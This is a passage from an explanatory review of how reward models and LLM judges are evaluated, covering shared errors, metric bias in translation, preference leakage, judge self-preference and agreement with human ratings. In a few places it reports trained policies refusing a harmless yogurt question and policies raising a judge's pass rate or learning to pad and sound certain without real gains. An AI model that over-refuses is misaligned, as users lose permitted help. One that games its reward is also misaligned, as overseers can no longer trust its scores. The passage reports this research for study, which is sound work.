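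Baldo and colleagues used the new model for training, but the result also matters for evaluation. If they had used it to grade the first policy, it would probably have penalized many of that policy's habits and revealed a gap. It would have been less useful for detecting exploits that nobody had yet described. The almost unchanged test accuracy did not indicate this. Human ratings might have, but the study measured quality only with LLM judges.

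### How to read a gap

In the statistical model of shared errors, the widening gap between the two scores measures growth in the training reward's private error, the only part of its gain that the evaluator does not share. The gap shows that some of the apparent improvement depends on which reward model is used to score the outputs.

A gap doesn't show that the policy has become worse. In the worked example, true quality rose by 1.25 while a gap of about 0.6 opened. That gap was only half of the total overstatement, because the shared error had grown just as much. As long as optimisation doesn't reduce the shared error, the real gain is at most the evaluator's gain. A fall in the evaluator's score is therefore much stronger evidence of a worse policy than a gap is, because true quality must then have fallen at least as far.

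Before drawing either conclusion, researchers need to rule out two simpler causes. The evaluator may use a narrower scale, so that the same improvement earns fewer points. It may also have learned a different standard because other people labelled its data, and so give lower scores to something the first group of labellers wanted. Reading the responses is often enough to tell. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained to put harmlessness first on HH-RLHF prompts refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward scored such refusals positively and a held-out reward model scored them negatively, and a reader can see that the held-out model was right because the question is harmless.

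The same study found no such problem on BeaverTails, a dataset of genuinely harmful prompts, where refusing is the correct response. A reward model that favours refusal too strongly can look faultless on such prompts, so the lack of a gap may only reflect the choice of prompts. It may also mean that optimisation hasn't gone far enough. If Bai and colleagues had stopped at 100,000 samples, they would have seen the two reward models agree closely.

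If the training reward model and the separately trained evaluator share an error in full, neither a wider range of prompts nor longer training would reveal it. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't distinguish such an error from real quality, and the summaries without numbers are a practical example. Agreement between the two models does rule out a large error that only the training reward has, on the prompts tested and at the level of optimisation reached. That helps developers who are worried about chance patterns in a small or noisy set of comparisons, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the new policy to the old one.

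## Experiments that vary how closely the evaluator is related to the training signal

If shared errors inflate an evaluator's scores, the inflation should be larger when the evaluator is more closely related to the signal used to train the policy. Researchers can test this by scoring the same outputs with several evaluators, some closely related to that signal and others distantly. Machine translation is a good place to start because human raters have also judged the same outputs.

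### Translation metrics and the translations they choose

Lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics such as COMET, MetricX and BLEURT are networks trained on human ratings of translations, so they closely resemble reward models. Some neural metrics need a reference, and others need only the source text.

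A system can also use a metric to choose its output. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system samples many candidate translations of a sentence and uses the metric to score each one, with the other candidates as references. It returns the candidate with the highest average score, which is roughly the one most similar to the rest according to the metric. If the metric needs no reference, the system can return the highest-scoring candidate directly, which is best-of-n sampling.

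A metric was already known to overrate outputs selected with it, so some researchers evaluated with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether that works. They sampled 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs, used each metric to select among them, and scored the selections with all the other metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

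| Translations chosen by | XCOMET-XXL score | MetricX score (lower is better) | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 82.3 | 1.58 | 57.2 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 89.9 | 1.25 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 86.6 | 1.43 | 51.7 |
| MetricX | 85.5 | 0.66 | 50.3 |
| BLEURT | 83.8 | 1.35 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 82.6 | 1.54 | 58.6 |

On XCOMET-XXL, translations chosen with XCOMET-XXL itself scored 7.6 points above greedy decoding. The gain was 4.3 points for translations chosen with CometKiwi23-XXL, a metric from the same family, 3.2 points for those chosen with MetricX, and only 0.3 points for those chosen with chrF. By contrast, chrF scored the translations chosen with each neural metric below the greedy output. These scores can't show whether chrF or the neural metrics are more accurate, because chrF gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

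Human ratings can show whether other neural metrics share the bias of the one used to choose the outputs. For six language pairs, Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages, with one rater marking all the versions of a given passage. Translations chosen by a single neural metric were generally no better than greedy output. In four cases they were significantly worse, including MetricX's choices from Chinese into English, even though other neural metrics had scored them as significantly better. Evaluating with a different neural metric had not removed the bias.

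One of the Chinese sentences means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." The greedy translation is correct. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a version in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. Both metrics scored that version above the greedy one, so evaluating with either would have missed the other's error. CometKiwi23-XXL scored it below the greedy translation even though it is related to XCOMET-XXL, so related metrics don't share every error.

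Kovacs and colleagues suspect that single metrics reward fluency at the expense of accuracy. MetricX compares candidates with one another without using the source, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates can be selected. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric, perhaps because greedy output was less fluent then and had more room to improve.

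Choosing with several metrics at once worked better. The most successful ensemble ranked all 128 candidates by each metric, including lexical ones, and took the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found its choices significantly better than greedy output overall, and the best of any system in five of the six language pairs. We would expect this if each metric makes many errors that the other metrics don't share. However, only one rater judged each translation, so the smaller differences between systems are uncertain.

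In other systems too, scores rise more on evaluators closely related to the metric being optimised. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller English-to-German translation model. Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and the score of the related metric COMETKiwi by 4.9, while BLEU fell by 0.5. Choosing with BLEURT raised COMETKiwi by only 1.2. The same tendency appeared in two variants of MBR decoding and in summarisation, but there were no human ratings to show how much of the gain was real.

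### Metric interference

A metric can also shape a policy indirectly, by selecting its training data. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or related ones, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They trained four copies of a small Gemma model, each on 80,000 translation examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. On English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. CometKiwi gave 73.0 to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection, 72.1 to MetricX's, 68.5 to xCOMET's and 67.8 to the one trained on random examples.

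Filtering scored better than random selection on most of the metrics, including BLEU, so the gain is probably real. But which filter scored best depended on the metric.

Choosing among finished translations distorted the scores more than filtering did. When the choice was made with COMET, translations whose chrF score had not changed still gained almost two COMET points on average. According to a published conversion, a gain of that size would normally mean people prefer the new system 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

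Pombal and colleagues repeated the Chinese-to-English test with two LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Higher is better in every column.

| Translations chosen by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.3 | 48.9 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.8 | 47.0 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.0 | 47.2 |

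The translations each judge chose scored much higher with that judge and slightly higher with the other, but lower on both dedicated metrics, COMET and chrF. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so their quality may not have fallen. But anyone using one LLM judge to check the other would have reported an improvement and missed the drop in both metrics.

Human ratings do exist for the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation contest. One entrant, Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its output. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched human judgments when comparing Tower-v2 with other systems, with 1 being a perfect match. COMET scored 0.83, no worse than MetricX and xCOMET at 0.82. The lexical metric chrF scored 0.60.

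That last figure complicates the advice to pick a distant evaluator. An unrelated evaluator measures the gain correctly only if its errors are independent of the selection, and chrF's errors probably aren't. Selection with neural metrics tends to favour wording further from the reference, which chrF penalises, so chrF may be biased against the selected outputs.

### Preference leakage

Chatbot developers often have one language model write training examples and a related model judge the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how much this inflates the judge's ratings. They distinguish three cases, in which the data generator and the judge are the same model, one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on its output, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

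GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, starting from a version that had not yet learned from any chatbot. They then compared the trained copies in pairs. The judges for each pair were the two models whose answers had been used to train it.

Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For student i, the excess is

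excess(i) = [ WR(i, i) − A ] / A, where A = [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ] / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of excess(i) and excess(j). If each judge gives its own student 60% and the rival 40%, A is 50% and the score is 20%. A difference in quality that both judges recognise doesn't count. If both give GPT-4o's student 70%, the score is zero.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Two judges would produce a score of 23.6% if each gave its own student about 62%. Students built on Qwen-2.5-14B showed a similar pattern.

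The score measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't identify which one is biased. Both large values involve Gemini, so unusual preferences in that one judge could have produced them. The value near zero, for GPT-4o and Llama, could mean either that both are unbiased or that they share a bias, which the score would miss.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation, using the GPT and Gemini models and Mistral students.

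| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

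In the two cases of indirect training, the judge's answers trained a Mistral model, and that model's answers trained the student. The extra step hardly weakened the effect. The drop in the score for distant versions is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges. Erratic verdicts pull win rates towards 50%, which would lower the score even if the relationship were just as close.

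In all the cases above, the student copied text. In the test most relevant to reward models, the related model only chose between two existing responses and the student learned from those choices by DPO. Leakage fell to 5.2%, so most of the inflation seems to come from the wording of the training examples. This is mildly reassuring for an evaluator that shares only labels with the training reward. But DPO on a fixed set of pairs is weak optimisation, and a policy that keeps generating new responses has more chances to find ones the judge overrates.

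The students seem to inherit style rather than quality. The judges did about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked to identify their own students' responses, but a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style while keeping their content, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. However, the rewriting may also have removed real differences in quality.

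To check GPT-4's judgments against people's, the team collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a chatbot related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other response than when they had preferred the related chatbot's. However, the team did not compare GPT-4 with an unrelated judge. If Vicuna's answers tend to look better than they are, any LLM judge might have made the same mistakes.

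### Reward models and familiar text

Reward models may favour certain styles even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models on 4,800 responses by 24 language models. For each response they asked how predictable the text was to a given language model m, compared with nine others:

relative familiarity = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other nine)

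Subtracting the median removes what makes a text predictable to every model, such as plain wording. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the difference and the reward.

The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. The results don't fit the idea that each reward model gives higher scores to text that is familiar to its own base model.

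| Reward model | Base model | Correlation with base model's familiarity | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

The fifth reward model, an older one built on DeBERTa, also had its highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B. If this is a bias, reward models with quite different base models share it, so choosing an evaluator with a different base would not correct it. However, Fein and colleagues cite a separate analysis from the benchmark RewardBench 2, which found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

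The correlation may not reflect a bias, because text that is more familiar to Qwen2.5-7B could also be better, and the measure does not control for quality. It also pools responses to 2,400 prompts, although raw rewards are not comparable across prompts. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the kind of question rather than the style of the answer.

Fein and colleagues' other tests give firmer evidence, because the correct answers are known. All five reward models penalised hedging: adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer made them choose it over a wrong one 23 percentage points less often on average. The models differed on length. On school mathematics, the DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was padded, whereas AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56%. A policy that learned to pad its answers for the DeBERTa model would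 therefore score lower with AllenAI's, but one that learned to sound certain would score higher with both.

Evaluators that are not obviously related can share errors in other settings too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes policies that raised their judge's pass rate on mathematics problems while their accuracy stayed flat. It also reports that the errors carried over to judges from other model families.

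### Preferred because better

A judge may be right to favour models related to it. If GPT-4o writes better answers than Gemini, a model trained on GPT-4o's answers will probably also be better than one trained on Gemini's, and a competent judge should score it higher. The translation study checked for this by having people rate the same translations, and they found no general improvement. Most chatbot studies have no such human check.

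Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 language models compare their own answers with those of seven others on tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 95%.

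A judge could achieve the same result without any judging, by always voting for itself, if its own answer were correct in 97% of such pairs. The pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right are more informative. In those, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to prefer their own answers even when those are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

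Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a judge's own answer was inferior, they replaced it with an equally inferior answer from another model and asked the judge to compare that with the same rival answer. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer than for the substitute.

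In reproductions of earlier experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied by judge. On AlpacaEval prompts, the three smallest Qwen2.5 judges showed no excess, but the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions favored their own inferior answers 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points more than other models' inferior answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the excess was 22.9 points. Three other LLM judges had decided which answers to these prompts were inferior, so errors common to all the judges could have gone undetected.

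Roytburg and colleagues' control could be adapted to held-out reward models. For each prompt, researchers would take one response from a policy whose training signal is related to the evaluator and one from a policy whose training signal is not, matched so that people rate the two equally good. In the statistical model of shared errors, subtracting one of the evaluator's scores from the other cancels true quality and leaves, on average, the difference in shared error. Researchers would then score the same responses with a second evaluator, related to the other policy's training signal instead. If the gap between the scores reverses, the relationship between evaluator and training signal is the likely cause. If the gap stays the same, both evaluators probably overrate something about the first policy's responses, such as their length.

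The matching would need several ratings per response because a single rating is noisy. If one policy is better overall, its responses will on average be truly better than their matches, even when both have the same single rating. A fair evaluator would then score that policy's responses higher and appear biased. None of the experiments described here includes this full test on reward models.

### From translation to open-ended chat

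The mechanism should also apply to reward models, because neural metrics and reward models learn from similar kinds of human judgement, and in both fields selection favours whatever the evaluators' training leads them to overrate. Kovacs and colleagues expect that DPO and RLHF may suffer less than direct selection by a metric, because neither uses the evaluation metric itself, but that related training data could still cause the same problem.

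The size of the bias is much less likely to carry over from translation to chat. A source text fixes a translation's content and, roughly, its length, but a chat answer can become longer, more confident or more flattering, so there are more ways to raise an evaluator's score without helping the user. The translation experiments also used selection from at most 256 candidates, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point.

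Disagreement between evaluators is also harder to interpret in chat. Gehrmann points out that metrics usually measure narrow, defined qualities, whereas a reward model must cover many tasks and often encodes one organisation's rules, such as which requests to refuse. A low score from an unrelated reward model may therefore reflect only another developer's rules.

The ensemble that worked for translation may also be hard to reproduce for open-ended chat. It mixed neural and lexical metrics, which fail in very different ways. Chat usually has no reference answer for a lexical metric to use, and the models in a panel of only reward models would probably share many errors, as those in Afrin and Shihab's panel did.

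## Agreement with people on individual responses

Comparing evaluators with one another can't reveal an error that they all share, so researchers also need to compare their scores with human choices. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred from a pair. Random guessing gets 50%. Because both responses answer the same prompt, any constant that the model adds to all scores for that prompt cancels out. The measure also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores.

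### The ceiling on accuracy

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy on labels from people who disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and the dataset records the choice of one person picked at random. A reward model that scores A higher matches the label 80% of the time. Over a test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of people in the majority.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, which doesn't show how large the majority is. The rate at which two labellers agree gives a range. If a share p of people prefer A, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When the average agreement rate is a, the ceiling lies between

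a and [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%. The lower value applies if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and the upper value if every majority is the same size. A reward model that scores 73% on such labels could therefore be at the ceiling or as much as eleven points below it. A reward model can match a labeller more often than another labeller would, because it learns from many people's choices and can predict the majority.

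Researchers can raise the ceiling by collecting several labels for each pair and testing against the majority. They can also drop the pairs people disagree on, but this makes the test easier and removes the close calls, which matter most when comparing two strong chatbots.

### A test set relabelled by GPT-4

*Elephant in the Room* tests ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers thought many of the human labels were wrong, so they had GPT-4 choose between the two responses in each pair four times. If it chose the same response at least three times, they labeled that response as preferred. They discarded pairs on which GPT-4 chose each response twice, pairs whose preferred response was toxic, and pairs with identical or empty responses.

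The table shows results for seven of the reward models. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts of how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label.

| Reward model | Mixed test set | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 66.5% | 45.3% | 66.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 59.4% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.2% | 73.6% | 71.4% |
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 61.8% | 25.4% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
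| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| Starling-34B | 80.2% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Original human choices | 71.6% | 62.2% | 76.0% |

Earlier alignment studies had used several of these reward models, and some did no better than guessing. Beaver-7B's 25.4% on helpfulness is so far below chance that its scores must have been informative but reversed. These results support the paper's warning against using a reward model without testing it.

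The ranking of the reward models is less certain, because the test measures agreement with GPT-4. On the mixed set, GPT-4 reversed the human label in 1,376 of the 4,851 remaining pairs, or 28%. The human labellers would therefore score only 71.6%, below both Starling models. Some of their labels were surely mistakes, but in other cases they may have judged the responses by different criteria. The researchers told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, even on the harmlessness set, where it reversed 38% of the labels. Their prompt also always listed the human-preferred response first, so any position bias in GPT-4 would have affected the new labels.

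Starling-34B had an advantage on such a test because it was trained on GPT-4's preferences, as Hugging Face's *Starling-RM-34B* model card confirms. Its 80.2% accuracy therefore measures agreement with the labeller it learned from. Its agreement with the original human labels on this set could be anywhere from 52% to 91%, depending on which pairs it got wrong. The range for GPT-J is 38% to 95%, so the published accuracies don't establish which model agrees more with people.

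The same circularity affects another experiment in the paper. The researchers trained policies with DPO on the original data and on the cleaned data, then graded them with Starling-34B. Cleaning raised the score on the mixed set from −10.1 to −9.4 for a Pythia policy and from −9.3 to −9.0 for a LLaMA policy. GPT-4 had supplied the cleaned labels and also shaped the evaluator, so a gain was likely whether or not people would have noticed any improvement.

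### Human scores for trained policies

*Elephant in the Room* also compares reward models with people directly. Three postgraduates scored responses from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model after reinforcement learning. They considered harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and fluency, and the researchers averaged their scores. The plots showed little relationship between GPT-J's scores and these averages, while Starling-34B's scores rose with them reasonably well. The researchers concluded that Starling-34B was suitable as an evaluator and GPT-J was not.

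This is the right kind of evidence, since the responses came from an optimised policy and people judged them. But each plotted point is an average over a fifth of a test set, which hides how often the reward model and the annotators disagree about individual responses. With five points per test set, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and the paper reports no coefficients. The fifths also contain different prompts, so each reward model's prompt offsets can move the points up or down.

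A second human test supports Starling-34B more strongly. The researchers trained the Alpaca model separately against each of four reward models, and annotators compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The policies trained with Starling-7B and Pythia-6.9B each won 80% of the time and lost 2% and 8%, respectively. Those trained with Ziya-7B and Beaver-7B won 58% and 51%. Starling-34B's scores on the mixed set ranked the four policies in the same order, but its scores on the helpfulness set placed the Pythia-6.9B policy ahead of the Starling-7B policy.

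### Benchmarks with checkable answers

One way to avoid the ceiling is to ask questions on which people shouldn't disagree. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to score the one acceptable response above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

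The labels depend little on human preference. Two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate, and computer programs checked whether responses obeyed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the researchers used majority voting among answers and then checked every item by hand. In the "focus" category, a language model altered the prompt to produce bad responses that did not properly address the original. The sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one.

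The best reward model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5%. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than they did on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of responses.

Part of that drop comes from the format. If the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, a reward model that gets 76% of pairs right will pick the one good response out of four only 55% of the time. A given score on RewardBench 2 is therefore harder to reach than the same pairwise accuracy. The benchmark measures how well a reward model spots defects, which is only part of predicting what people will prefer. Malik and colleagues found that it predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well,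 but that a high-scoring reward model could work badly in reinforcement learning if it came from a different model family than the policy.

### Accuracy on real votes

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. One is a private model that Arena built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 network and trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Both scored the same pairs, and the study left out tie votes.

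| Type of prompt | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Across all 891 pairs, Arena's model picked the voter's choice about 75% of the time and the public model about 62%. The samples are small, and for coding the public model's 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so the model may have done no better than guessing.

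The public model does much better on RewardBench 2, averaging 78.4% despite the harder format. The wrong answers there have a definite defect, often one the researchers introduced deliberately. Arena voters usually choose between two serious attempts, and may decide based on tone, length or layout. A reward model can be good at spotting errors but poor at predicting these choices.

Arena's model had seen millions of votes from the same site, so it could have learned what Arena's users like, including preferences that other people might not share. The model is also four times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the data. It's unclear how much room for improvement remains, because Li and colleagues don't report how often two Arena users agree about the same pair. Leaving out ties probably raised the highest achievable agreement, but 74% could still be close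 to it. The higher figures for mathematics fit the idea that people disagree less when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

### High correlation, poor choices

Researchers sometimes report the correlation between an evaluator's scores and human ratings over all responses to all prompts. This correlation can be high even when the evaluator is useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt. In this invented example, people rate response A one point above response B on every prompt.

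| Prompt | Human rating of A | Human rating of B | Evaluator's score for A | Evaluator's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation across the six responses is 0.92 because the evaluator has learned which prompts get good answers, but for each prompt it gives the worse response the higher score.

In general, the overall correlation is a weighted sum:

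overall = √(b₁b₂) × (correlation between prompt averages) + √(w₁w₂) × (correlation within prompts)

Here b₁ is the share of the variance in the evaluator's scores that comes from differences between prompts, and w₁ is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the reference ratings, these shares are b₂ and w₂. Only the second term helps in choosing a response.

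Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both parts on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four competent responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt won, with ties broken at random. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. With these figures, the formula attributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 to the judge's ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt.

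Landesberg used a measure called recovery to express what this costs:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge found the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Recovery was low partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

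Most of the ties disappeared when the judge compared two responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response. In two small tests where the judge compared all four responses in pairs, recovery instead fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5.

Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts, and all had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

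| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy comparisons also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, but the judge was no better at telling the four competent responses apart.

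The reference scores are probably not human ratings. Landesberg describes them as stored labels from an earlier project. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used the same design, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. If the labels came from there, GPT-5.2's lead in the table may partly reflect its relationship to GPT-5. The main test would also have compared GPT-5 with itself, which would make a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 surprisingly low. Noise could explain some of this, because GPT-5 scored each response only once in the earlier project, at a setting that makes its scores vary. Landesberg's study is therefore better evidence that overall correlation can mislead than of how well any judge agrees with people.

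Reward models rarely produce ties, because their scores are continuous. But overall correlation is an even less reliable measure of agreement for them, since it can be too high or too low. A reward model could rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still have a low overall correlation with human ratings, because its scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt.

A reward model that chooses poorly on single prompts can still be useful for comparing whole chatbots, because averaging over many prompts removes errors that don't consistently favour one chatbot.

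### Reward models agree more with one another than with people

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether two reward models make the same mistakes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten open reward models and people rank the same items. The human ranking came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see a pair of items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million such choices, covering more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Because there was only one prompt, per-prompt offsets in the scores can't affect the result.

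The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and people, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39, and the average corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs.

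The reward models agree with each other more than they would if their errors were independent. If the scores are normally distributed, the tau of 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.44. Two reward models with that correlation and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.44² = 0.19 with each other, or a tau of about 0.12. The observed tau between them is 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.76. If the human ranking is correct, their errors must have a correlation of about 0.7.

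Reward models share some clear departures from people's rankings. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320th. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with people and 5,913th on average with the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd and 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learned to penalise such terms because they appear so often in the rejected responses of harmlessness data. A second reward model trained on similar data would probably repeat the first one's low score for a harmless answer that used one of these terms.

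The pretrained network also seems to contribute. In a related test, ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked the tokens similarly, and sharing a base model explained a small part of the remaining similarity. The models still differed considerably. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. All ten came from the Gemma 2 or Llama 3 families, and several shared a developer, so a more varied group might agree less.

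The task is very different from grading chatbots. The answers averaged about two words, while developers train reward models on whole replies, where relevance, accuracy and clarity matter more than whether a concept is admirable. The reward models also scored answers to a question about what is "greatest", whereas EloEverything's visitors saw pictures and could interpret "rank higher" however they liked. Those visitors were not a representative sample of the public. Some of the reward models' shared preferences may reflect a sensible reading of "greatest" rather than an error. "Unconditional love" is a reasonable answer to that question, even if the website's visitors prefer the universe. The correlation of 0.7 therefore can't be used to estimate agreement on ordinary chatbot responses. For that, researchers would need several reward models' scores and several people's ratings for the same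 full-length answers.

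## Agreement with people on the ranking of chatbots

Developers mostly use evaluators to compare whole chatbots. To test an evaluator at that task, researchers need a human ranking of the same chatbots.

### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. It used three kinds of judge to compare successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of open chatbots, with the ChatGPT of the time, a GPT-3.5 model. After the third round of RLHF, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat higher on more than half of the prompts, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The latest version's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though its win rate was still above 60%. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version in 36% of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT in 32.5% and called the other 31.5% ties.

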